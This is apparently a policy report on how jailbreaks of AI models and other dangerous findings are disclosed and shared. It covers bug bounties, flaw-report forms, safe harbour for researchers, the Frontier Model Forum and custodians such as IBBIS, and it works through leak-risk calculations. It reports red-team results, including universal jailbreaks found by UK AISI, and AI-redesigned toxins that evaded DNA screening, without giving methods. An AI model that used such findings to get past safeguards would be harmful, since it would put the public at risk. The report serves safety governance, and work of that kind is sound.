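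The open and closed tests differed in too many ways to conclude that open testing found what closed testing missed. The public attacked a different version, with fewer questions to get past. Luck could also explain much of the gap. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, as in the open test, a 3,000-hour test would find none with probability e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%. Even if they found one every 1,000 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 5% of the time. These calculations treat every hour as equally productive, which is unrealistic, since all four successes came at the end of the week. Still, they suggest that 3,000 hours of testing without a break is weaker evidence of a system's security than it may seem.

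Anthropic warned that the open test was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could update them and watch for suspicious users.

Counting only universal jailbreaks makes a defence look stronger. The programmer Simon Willison objected to this before the open test ended, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps (Willison, 2025). He has a point, because an attacker needs particular answers and does not care whether they came from one prompt or several. But a universal jailbreak is much easier to pass on to people with no skill of their own. OpenAI's original rules sensibly offered a smaller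 prize for a set of prompts that together answered every question. OpenAI has since dropped that fixed prize, although it can still reward partial successes.

Outsiders learned from Anthropic's tests because the company published the results of both the open and the closed one. For the open test, it also named the winners and admitted faults in its grader. The grader had refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question, and rerunning it would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. If a similar fault denied somebody a prize in OpenAI's biology bounty, the NDA would probably stop them from complaining in public.

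Unlike publishing totals, open entry gives anyone who succeeds a working jailbreak and the harmful answers. Anthropic asked participants to follow its disclosure policy, but a malicious participant could have ignored the request. The danger is limited when the target is a demonstration that closes after a week, but it would be much greater with the most capable model on sale. A closed bounty with published results therefore seems the better design for biology.

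### When a flaw affects several developers

Suppose the biologist's jailbreak works on OpenAI's model and on two rivals' models. If she has already signed the bounty NDA, warning the rivals could breach it. OpenAI could warn them itself, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could plausibly affect them.

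She could have told all three companies before she signed anything. The bounty discourages this, because the main prize has usually gone to the first successful entrant, and somebody else might win while she is writing to the other companies. OpenAI also hasn't explained in its announcements whether telling a rival first would disqualify her. The exception for other affected developers that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would remove the conflict and do OpenAI little harm, as long as the rivals also kept the prompt confidential.

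Even a researcher with no NDA would have a good deal of paperwork to complete. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Researchers had repeatedly asked members of the team where to report flaws that affected several developers, and were often told to fill in several forms, each with its own requirements. Many of these researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

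### Standard reports and a shared centre

Computer security solved much of this problem with an intermediary. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports of software flaws and helps contact every affected company. Several researchers have wanted something similar for AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts the security procedure to AI models and defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the model's makers set out.

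Organisers tried that approach in 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Participants received a document describing what a model was for and had to provide statistical evidence that the model fell short of that description. An independent panel settled disputes. A biology bounty could also use such a panel if its members signed the same NDA as the testers. The company would then not be the only judge of its own safeguards.

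In 2025 Longpre and co-authors called for standard flaw reports, wider disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared coordination centre. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could distribute reports by tag. Meta, for example, might subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to those tagged as cybersecurity risks.

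FLARE-AI is a working version of part of this idea. The person reporting a flaw first says whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has about 30. The software then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. It suggests recipients based on the models named, and the reporter chooses which of them receive it. By default the system keeps no copy.

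By mid-2026 the system had seen some adoption, but it was hard to measure how much. Longpre and colleagues had consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They reported that several of their partners had committed to receiving reports through the system, but advising on a form is easier than acting on the reports that arrive through it. Their list of consulted organisations did not include xAI or Moonshot, the two companies in this report's earlier cases of slow or missing replies. A standard form also cannot ensure that a company reads the reports it receives.

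For dangerous findings, the more serious objection is that a centre that distributes reports also spreads the hazard. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three recipients and 18% with ten. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports. It is designed to send technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

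Its treatment of child sexual abuse material suggests a better way to handle reports about biology. The system blocks ordinary submission of reports on such material, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime, and directs people to specialised authorities. Some of the experts suggested going further by sending the evidence to the authorities and a cleaned-up report, naming the model and the type of problem, to everyone else. None of the three opening questions is about weapons. Adding one would let the system treat a biological jailbreak the same way, sending the full prompt only to the affected developers.

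A milder objection is that small companies may lack the staff to connect their systems to a common format. Another is that people disagree about which behaviour counts as a flaw, and whoever designs the categories has some influence over the answer.

### Safe harbour

A researcher who reports a flaw may lose her account or fear a lawsuit because of how she found it. Companies' terms of service generally forbid jailbreaking. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who jailbreak its models in good faith under stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to make two such promises, one legal and one technical.

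The legal promise is that the company will not sue. The main concern was two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over breaking technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unsettled how far either law covers tricking a chatbot, but companies have used such laws against security researchers before. Under the proposal, the company also should not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

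The company's technical promise is not to suspend a good-faith researcher's account, or at least to restore it after a fair appeal. In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules allow, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

The authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the proposal. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him after he documented its image generator copying existing works, and the lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars. The authors also observed that some researchers avoided the most dangerous subjects or shared their results only with close contacts. Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They note that it omits people who decided not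 to do the research at all, so the deterrent effect could be larger than it appears.

An attacker who claims to be a researcher gains little from the legal promise, because a court or reviewer judges the person's behaviour afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak would have broken the rules and lost the protection.

This objection is stronger against the technical promise, at least in biology. Suspending an account may interrupt a real attempt to make a weapon, and a company cannot tell from a series of questions about a pathogen who is asking them. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors suggested that universities and non-profits could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse. That would bring back the vetting problems described earlier, including the exclusion of people without an institution. Their other suggestion, a transparent appeal, fits biology better. The company could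 suspend the account at once and restore it quickly if the researcher's explanation held up.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the authors still found the scope unclear. Stanford HAI, a research institute at the same university as several of the study's authors, reported that none of the seven developers studied offered comprehensive protection.

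In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its client companies can adopt. Those that do must treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise not to take legal action and to support researchers sued by others. Companies can advertise this with a banner on their HackerOne profile, as CyberScoop reported. It is not clear which of the largest AI developers have signed up, and none seems to have adopted the full 2024 proposal.

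### After a refusal

If OpenAI turns the biologist down, she can try its public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March 2026 for abuse and safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Jailbreaks that only make a model rude or reveal information anyone can find with a search engine are out of scope. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. A biological jailbreak could easily meet the first condition but may fail the second, because blocking one prompt often leaves similar ones working.

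She can also report to the CERT Coordination Center, which accepts reports, including anonymous ones, of flaws in any company's systems, or to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws. Neither is mainly for weapons-related jailbreaks. It would be safer for her to describe the problem first and ask how to send the prompt securely than to paste it into a web form.

Unlike the people OpenAI accepted, she hasn't signed the bounty NDA, so she can tell every affected developer and a government as well. But accepted participants are invited to ask the forbidden questions, while she would be breaking the ordinary terms of service and would look much like an attacker to the company. She would most likely lose her account, which may also be the one she uses for the rest of her work. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven developers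 they studied.

She could avoid that risk by studying a model she can download and run on her own computer. This is one reason so much independent research in 2024 used Meta's Llama models, although Meta's licence let it withdraw permission to use them. But a weakness in a downloadable model may not exist in ChatGPT, and she needs an account to check.

Prosecution is less likely than a suspension, but researchers are not fully protected from it. Since 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. The policy was written for security flaws, so it is uncertain whether it covers research on a chatbot that gives weapons advice, and it does not stop a company from suing. Companies cannot promise immunity from criminal law either. In some countries, deliberately generating certain material is a crime whatever the reason, which is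 a particular concern with image and video models. A researcher without permission should therefore test only as much as she needs to confirm the flaw, and should check her local law before saving the output as evidence.

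## Sharing through an industry forum or an independent custodian

A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer rarely learns whether that company has warned its competitors. The largest American developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share dangerous findings. Scientists who want colleagues elsewhere to be able to check a dangerous result can instead give the material to a custodian, a separate body that stores it and decides on requests to see it.

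### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders, and all six members signed the voluntary agreement. It covers three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and this category includes information about the likely attackers. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

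A universal jailbreak clearly belongs in the first category and a worrying test result in the third. A flaw that a model finds in a phone doesn't clearly fit any category, because the agreement covers only risks unique to frontier AI (the most advanced models).

Before the agreement, the Forum had practised by sharing published material. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. This required little trust because the jailbreaks were already public. Unpublished jailbreaks are more sensitive, and the Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

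Antitrust law is part of the difficulty. Competitors that exchange confidential information risk a lawsuit, because a regulator may suspect them of coordinating their prices or products. Limiting the exchange to a narrow list of topics lowers the risk, since a jailbreak reveals little about a company's planned prices. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law. It does not seem to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot judge the terms. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, still saw some legal uncertainty in June 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), written for a congressional hearing, he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

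Members may use what they receive only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), all of which must serve safety or security. For example, a company that receives a rival's jailbreak may test its own models with it, strengthen its filters, plan for an emergency or generate artificial examples that train its model to close a known safety gap.

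The other members would find it hard to notice a breach of that rule. Examples that teach a model which biology questions to refuse may also teach it which ones to answer, and customers like a model that refuses less. A company could use the examples to improve its product and truthfully call the work safety training.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use the Forum for a commercial purpose, sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, especially by Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be a cheap way to copy the stronger model. OpenAI confirmed its part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. US officials have estimated that the copying costs American AI companies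 billions of dollars in profit each year.

This use also has a safety argument. Meserole told Congress that a copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. But the companies described the channel as a way to manage risks to national security and public safety, and it now also protects their revenue. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the shared information concerns weapons and how much concerns copying.

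### What outsiders cannot check

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including "jailbreak repositories". It said the exchange had helped companies make their models safer. The Forum had also used it to write guidance and assemble test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

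The Forum gave no figures. Outsiders don't know how many jailbreaks the companies have exchanged, whether all six contribute, how soon they share a new one or whether the recipients repair their own models. Nothing in particular suggests the claim is false, but it would be true even if each company had sent the others a single file. The Forum also depends on the companies for funding.

Outside evidence is a little discouraging. FLARE-AI, which drew on consultations with staff at four of the six members, found little sign that developers pass flaw reports to competitors. Both accounts could be accurate if the companies share what their own employees discover but not what outsiders report to them. The bounty programmes do not make clear whether a company may forward a prompt it has paid for.

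Members also have an incentive to take more than they give. Suppose each of the six companies discovers ten jailbreaks a year and three in ten work on any particular rival's model. If everyone shares everything, each company receives 50 jailbreaks from the other five, and about 15 of them work on its own model. A company that shares nothing still receives 50, and its rivals never learn about its ten weaknesses. If all six reason this way, nobody receives anything. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a version of this problem when it says that the value of sharing erodes quickly if participants fear legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

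Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it. Meserole argues that such channels should favour useful information over volume. A bare count of shared jailbreaks might encourage companies to send trivial ones. A better measure would be the proportion of shared jailbreaks that worked on the recipient's model and the typical time the recipient took to block them. The Forum could publish combined figures for all six members, so that no company would be embarrassed and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

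The agreement also covers only members. In February 2026 the Forum intended to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion. xAI was not a member, so the Forum gave it and OpenAI no way to tell each other about a jailbreak that worked on both Grok and ChatGPT. Including Chinese developers such as Moonshot would be harder, because American companies accuse some of them of copying and export rules may limit what anyone can send them. A jailbreak that six American companies have quietly blocked may keep working on a Chinese model.

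After the government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic started accepting reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in that model from anyone, outside the Forum and without an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

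### Sharing with government institutes

Developers also share findings with government testers, mainly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Meserole told Congress that many developers have voluntary one-to-one channels to the US government. By May 2026 five large developers, including xAI, had agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). xAI therefore has a channel to the government, but not to its rivals through the Forum.

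In these arrangements, a developer gives the testers early access to a model and may brief officials on a new ability, and the testers tell the developer which safeguards they defeated. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. UK AISI also built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. A few months earlier, more than 1,700 hours of attacks on an Anthropic defence had turned up no universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the targets differed, but a developer that never gave UK AISI access would probably have overestimated its safeguards.

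Unlike the Forum's members, the institutes do not sell competing models. But the developers take part voluntarily and could stop. They also worry about who else could see what they share. Meserole asked the government to clarify when the public could obtain sensitive material that companies had handed over voluntarily. American law lets people request government records, with exceptions for trade secrets and some other material. It is uncertain how those exceptions apply to a jailbreak.

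Mandatory reporting also makes companies more cautious. In slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Its published advice is to keep such reporting separate from information sharing between companies, because companies will tell each other less if every near miss they share triggers a legal duty. That prediction is plausible, but the separation also suits the companies, since regulators would hear about fewer near misses.

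The Fable 5 episode shows how badly sharing can go when the parties disagree about how serious a finding is. According to CNAS, the reports that reached US officials in June 2026 concerned researchers at Amazon and several other companies. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", but Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

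Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, which had set up a channel for this kind of finding more than a year earlier. Whether Amazon used it is not public. Either Amazon used the channel and it did not settle the matter, or Amazon had a serious finding and preferred to involve the government.

Several groups have since tried to agree on how to measure severity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Anthropic proposed a scale in July 2026, developed with its Project Glasswing partners, and the Forum later proposed a similar one. The Forum's draft covers cyberattacks and scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack that gain covers, how easily someone can use the jailbreak, and how easily someone can find it. The gain in ability matters most and limits the overall rating. A jailbreak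 that makes a model flood a website with traffic may score zero for gain, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime.

A common scale would have given Anthropic and the government something specific to argue about in June. It would not settle who applies the scale, and the Forum's members are the companies whose models are at fault. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) apply it instead. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, rate them and authorise any publication. Depending on the rating, the response could range from a patch to withdrawal of the model.

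That would take the grading away from the developers, but the NSA is a strange choice for the job because it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret. A process run by CAISI alone, with a deadline for telling every affected developer, would avoid most of that conflict of interest.

### The bird flu papers

Neither the Forum nor the institutes help a university scientist who wants to replicate a dangerous result. The US government tried to arrange access for such scientists in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to predict how flu will behave in people. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

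In December 2011 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government said it was preparing a system to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. People with such a need included health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks, who could have checked local viruses for the mutations that the two laboratories had identified.

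Nobody had settled who would store the details under this system, who would decide which people had a legitimate need for them, or how to stop recipients from passing them on. The recipients would be in many countries, some of which had supplied the virus samples that made such research possible and might resent having to apply to Washington for the results. Export law was another complication, because it generally exempts published basic research but can apply to unpublished details. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

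In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 people in Geneva, most of them flu experts, to discuss the papers. They favoured full publication after a delay. They concluded that publishing redacted versions was not workable, partly because it would be hard to create and regulate a system for sharing the redacted details in the time available.

The US board reviewed revised manuscripts the following month and reversed its advice. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The members had received new information about how the research could help monitor outbreaks, and Fouchier had clarified that his airborne virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The government never set up its system for giving the withheld details to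 selected scientists, and full publication made it unnecessary.

The board may well have been right to change its mind about the danger. But it had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from everyone, because the option it had first recommended did not exist, and a few months were not enough to build it during an international argument.

### Microsoft's protein files

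Microsoft's researchers avoided that problem by setting up the custodian before they published. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order use software to screen the orders for dangerous genes. In computer simulations, the researchers showed that AI design tools could redesign toxins such as ricin so that the software failed to recognise them. They had begun the work in late 2023 as a case study for a workshop, and they treated the result the way computer security researchers treat an unpatched flaw.

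The researchers worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and policymakers to develop improved screening, which companies then adopted around the world. *Science* published the study in October 2025, after the fixes were in place. The fixes removed only part of the danger, because the redesigned sequences and the software that produced them could still have helped an attacker. Microsoft therefore placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. In February 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, had announced the launch of IBBIS as an independent body based in Geneva.

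A scientist who wants the files sends IBBIS a request stating her identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The committee can treat the files differently according to their tier, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Unlike the Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by subject, these tiers sort the parts of a single study. A scientist who wants to check a statistical claim might need only the data, whereas someone developing a new screening method might be able to justify access to the software.

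If the committee approves, the researcher signs a usage agreement that IBBIS has tailored to her request, with non-disclosure terms. Microsoft has not said whether those terms let her publish a finding that the original study was wrong. They should, because otherwise the arrangement could preserve a mistake, as the botulinum redaction did. She could report her conclusion without printing any sequences.

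IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, although Microsoft does not say who would decide this or how often the risk would be reviewed. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over the files. This seems a sensible precaution, since IBBIS was less than two years old when the study appeared. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment, whose returns are meant to pay for storing and distributing the files in perpetuity. It copied the idea from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which has an endowment for the same reason.

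The editors of *Science* accepted this arrangement. According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard. Journals normally expect authors to make their data available, so without such an exception, authors would have to either publish the files or leave the paper unpublished.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published the number of requests, the number of approvals or the time a decision takes. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the system works, or even whether the committee has approved everyone, refused everyone or never received a request.

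There is some evidence that the arrangement has become a habit, at least for the people who designed it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether the improved software could also recognise short pieces of the redesigned genes. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and updated versions of the other two improved. The paper includes the method and overall results, but anyone who wants the supplementary data has to ask IBBIS. This is roughly what tiered access should look like. However, several of the paper's authors had also worked on the first study, so it does not show that outsiders can get the files.

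The custodian is also not fully separate from the researchers. Microsoft lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS as a contributor to the first study, and she is an author of the second. Her involvement probably helped IBBIS understand what it was guarding. But a critic who wanted the data to challenge the study would have to apply to an organisation whose staff had helped write it. IBBIS could reduce this problem by having people who took no part in the research decide on such requests.

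*Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium, founded in 2024, that maintains a shared definition of dangerous DNA sequences. A weakness in one screening tool often appears in others because they tend to share the same public databases and gaps in biological knowledge. The consortium's members have already handled several possible weaknesses together, including the Microsoft one. They have written data-sharing agreements based on computer security practice and are setting up a permanent working group. That group could deal with companies that need the material at once, so the custodian could concentrate on scientists who want it after the repair.

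### Forum and custodian compared

The Forum and IBBIS differ on nearly every point that matters to someone outside them.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | IBBIS, for Microsoft's files |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each company chooses what to share | A committee of biosecurity experts decides on each request |
| Who may ask? | The six members, with a trial for other developers planned | Any scientist who gives an identity, an affiliation and a purpose |
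| Who can audit it? | No outsider, as far as is known | No outsider, as far as is known |
| Who pays? | The AI industry | An endowment from Microsoft |
| What if it closes? | No published plan | Another trusted organisation takes over |

The most important difference between IBBIS and the Forum is who has to justify a decision. At IBBIS, an applicant can make a request, and someone could appeal or count a refusal. In the Forum, a company can keep a jailbreak to itself without making any visible decision, and its rivals cannot ask for something they have never heard of. A rule that members must share any universal jailbreak for biological weapons within a week, for example, would change that, but it would also make the agreement much less voluntary, and some members might leave.

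The Forum is better suited to urgent problems. Its members already know each other and have signed the contract, so an engineer at one company can send a prompt to an engineer at another without waiting for a committee. The recipients can also fix their own models, whereas most of the scientists who apply to IBBIS cannot fix anything themselves.

An endowment protects a custodian from a sponsor that loses interest or dislikes its decisions, whereas the Forum's companies could presumably reduce their support at any time. But a fixed sum pays for only a limited amount of work. Microsoft has not published the size of its gift. If it were $1 million and yielded 4% a year, IBBIS would have $40,000 to spend annually. If a careful review took ten hours of expert time at $100 an hour, that would pay for 40 requests a year, before any spending on storage or security. That might be plenty for one study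 on proteins, but it would be far too few for a popular collection of jailbreaks.

Neither the Forum nor IBBIS has a known outside auditor. Adding one would be fairly easy, because the auditor would not need to see any prompts or sequences. It could check a sample of the Forum's records to confirm that members shared what they say they shared, or a sample of refused applications at IBBIS to see whether the reasons were sound.

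### Whether a custodian could hold jailbreaks

Microsoft calls its arrangement a model for other fields. The main obstacle to using it for AI jailbreaks is that a jailbreak may stop working within a week, whereas a toxin sequence stays dangerous for years.

Suppose that half of all working jailbreaks stop working every 30 days, as developers block them or replace their models. If a custodian took 80 working days (about 112 calendar days) to decide on a request, as European regulators are supposed to do for platform data, only about 8% of the jailbreaks would still work. If it decided in two days, about 95% would. Protein data that took ten years to lose half its usefulness would lose only about 2% during the slower process. The 30-day figure is a guess, and the real one probably varies a great deal between companies.

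A slow custodian would be useless for getting a jailbreak repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a faster body, called a clearinghouse. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports on a scale that all the developers had helped write. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from money the developers had contributed, and release figures on how often each model failed and how long repairs took. The CERT Coordination Center has done much of this for ordinary software since 1988.

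A clearinghouse would be as fast as the Forum and, unlike the Forum, open to outsiders. It would still depend on the developers for its rewards and for permission to attack their models, since it would have to try a jailbreak to grade it. A company that disliked its grades could withdraw both. A law requiring the largest developers to take part could remove that threat.

Once a developer has repaired its model, the slower kind of custodian becomes useful. Researchers can use old jailbreaks to study how safeguards fail, train filters, and test whether a new model has the same weakness. Someone could also rerun the whole collection whenever a company released a model, because a repair in one version may not carry over to the next. IBBIS only has to store its files until somebody requests them, but a custodian for jailbreaks would have to employ people to keep testing the collection. The collection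 would also attract thieves as long as any of the jailbreaks still worked.

The custodian could relax its restrictions more often than IBBIS probably will. A jailbreak becomes less dangerous when the developer blocks it or when unrestricted tools offer the same capabilities. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's draft scale compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already do with existing models and tools, so the same jailbreak might score lower in 2028 than in 2026 even if nobody had fixed the flaw. The custodian could rate each item again every six months and publish those that no longer add to what attackers can do.

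Some findings stay dangerous even after a company tries to fix the problem. A jailbreak for a model that people can download keeps working on every copy. Harmful answers, such as accurate instructions for making a chemical weapon, can also remain dangerous after the company blocks the prompt that produced them. The custodian should store these answers separately under much stricter rules, or destroy them when nobody needs them as evidence.

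## How restricted findings escape

A custodian can keep a dangerous finding secret for decades, but the finding helps defenders only if some of them read it, and any reader can leak it.

A restricted finding can escape in four ways. A recipient may leak it deliberately, for money, out of anger or to pressure someone into fixing the problem. A recipient may also leak it by accident or be hacked. An unvetted contractor or supplier may have access to it. Finally, someone who was never told may discover the same result independently, which security researchers call rediscovery.

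Vetting and contracts work mainly against deliberate leaks. They do less about stolen laptops, hardly anything about a supplier nobody thought to vet, and nothing to stop someone else from discovering the same thing. Whoever restricted the finding may also be unable to tell how it became public. If a restricted jailbreak turns up on an anonymous forum, a recipient may have posted it, a thief may have taken it, or the poster may have found it independently.

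Sometimes the organization holding restricted information exposes it through carelessness. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Fortune's reporters learned of Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, because a security lapse had left details of the model in a public database.

### How the risk grows with the list

The chance that at least one recipient leaks a finding follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of several holders publishes it by mistake. If each of n people on a list has an independent 1% chance of leaking the finding in a given year, on purpose or by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

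| People on the list | At least one leak within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The risk of a leak depends as much on how long people have access to a finding as on how many people have it. Ten people who keep a secret for five years pose the same total risk as 50 people who keep it for one. A holder can therefore lower the risk without dropping anyone from the list by having recipients delete their copies as soon as their work is done.

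The 1% figure is only an illustration, since no holder seems to have published a leak rate. If the true figure were 0.1%, a list of 500 people would still have a 39% chance of a leak within a year. Keeping that chance to 10% would require each person's yearly chance of leaking to be at most one in 4,700, which no background check can establish.

Lists also tend to grow. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 named outside partners and about 40 other organisations. By late May it had roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access even at the start, and that a leak was bound to happen. A leak would indeed be likely, at about 86% within a year, if 2,000 people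 each had a 0.1% chance of causing one. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence.

All these figures hold only if people leak independently of each other. Suppose 500 recipients work at ten companies, each of which keeps the finding in one shared folder. If the only danger is that a hacker breaks into a folder, and each company has a 1% chance of that in a year, the chance of a leak is about 10%, however many people can open the folders. On real lists, staff can also leak on their own, so the true chance lies somewhere between 10% and 99%. To lower it, a holder with this kind of list should look at the companies' computer security before removing individuals.

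A longer list can also make each person on it more likely to leak. A leaker on a list of 500 has less reason to fear being identified, and people may guard a secret less carefully when they know hundreds of others have it. A formula that assumes each person's chance of leaking stays the same as the list grows would then understate the risk.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has shared dangerous findings with vetted companies since 2008 through its Active Protections Program (MAPP), one of the longest records of how such sharing works out. When Microsoft releases a security update, attackers study it to find the flaw it repairs, then attack customers who have not installed it. MAPP gives makers of antivirus software a head start on these attackers. Before the update is released, it sends them technical details of the flaw, steps that trigger it, and proof-of-concept code, a small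 program that demonstrates it. The companies must first sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Windows Remote Desktop. Within two days it learned that somebody had published code that could crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012), a director at Microsoft, wrote that the code appeared to match what the company had given its MAPP partners.

Outsiders also had evidence of the leak. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who discovered the flaw, recognised his own code in the published program. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers, and the Initiative denied leaking it. The program also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. The likely source was therefore Microsoft or one of its partners.

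In May 2012 Microsoft identified the partner as Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, and said that it had broken its NDA and been removed from the programme (Wee 2012, *MAPP Update*). Microsoft also said that it had strengthened its controls, but did not explain how.

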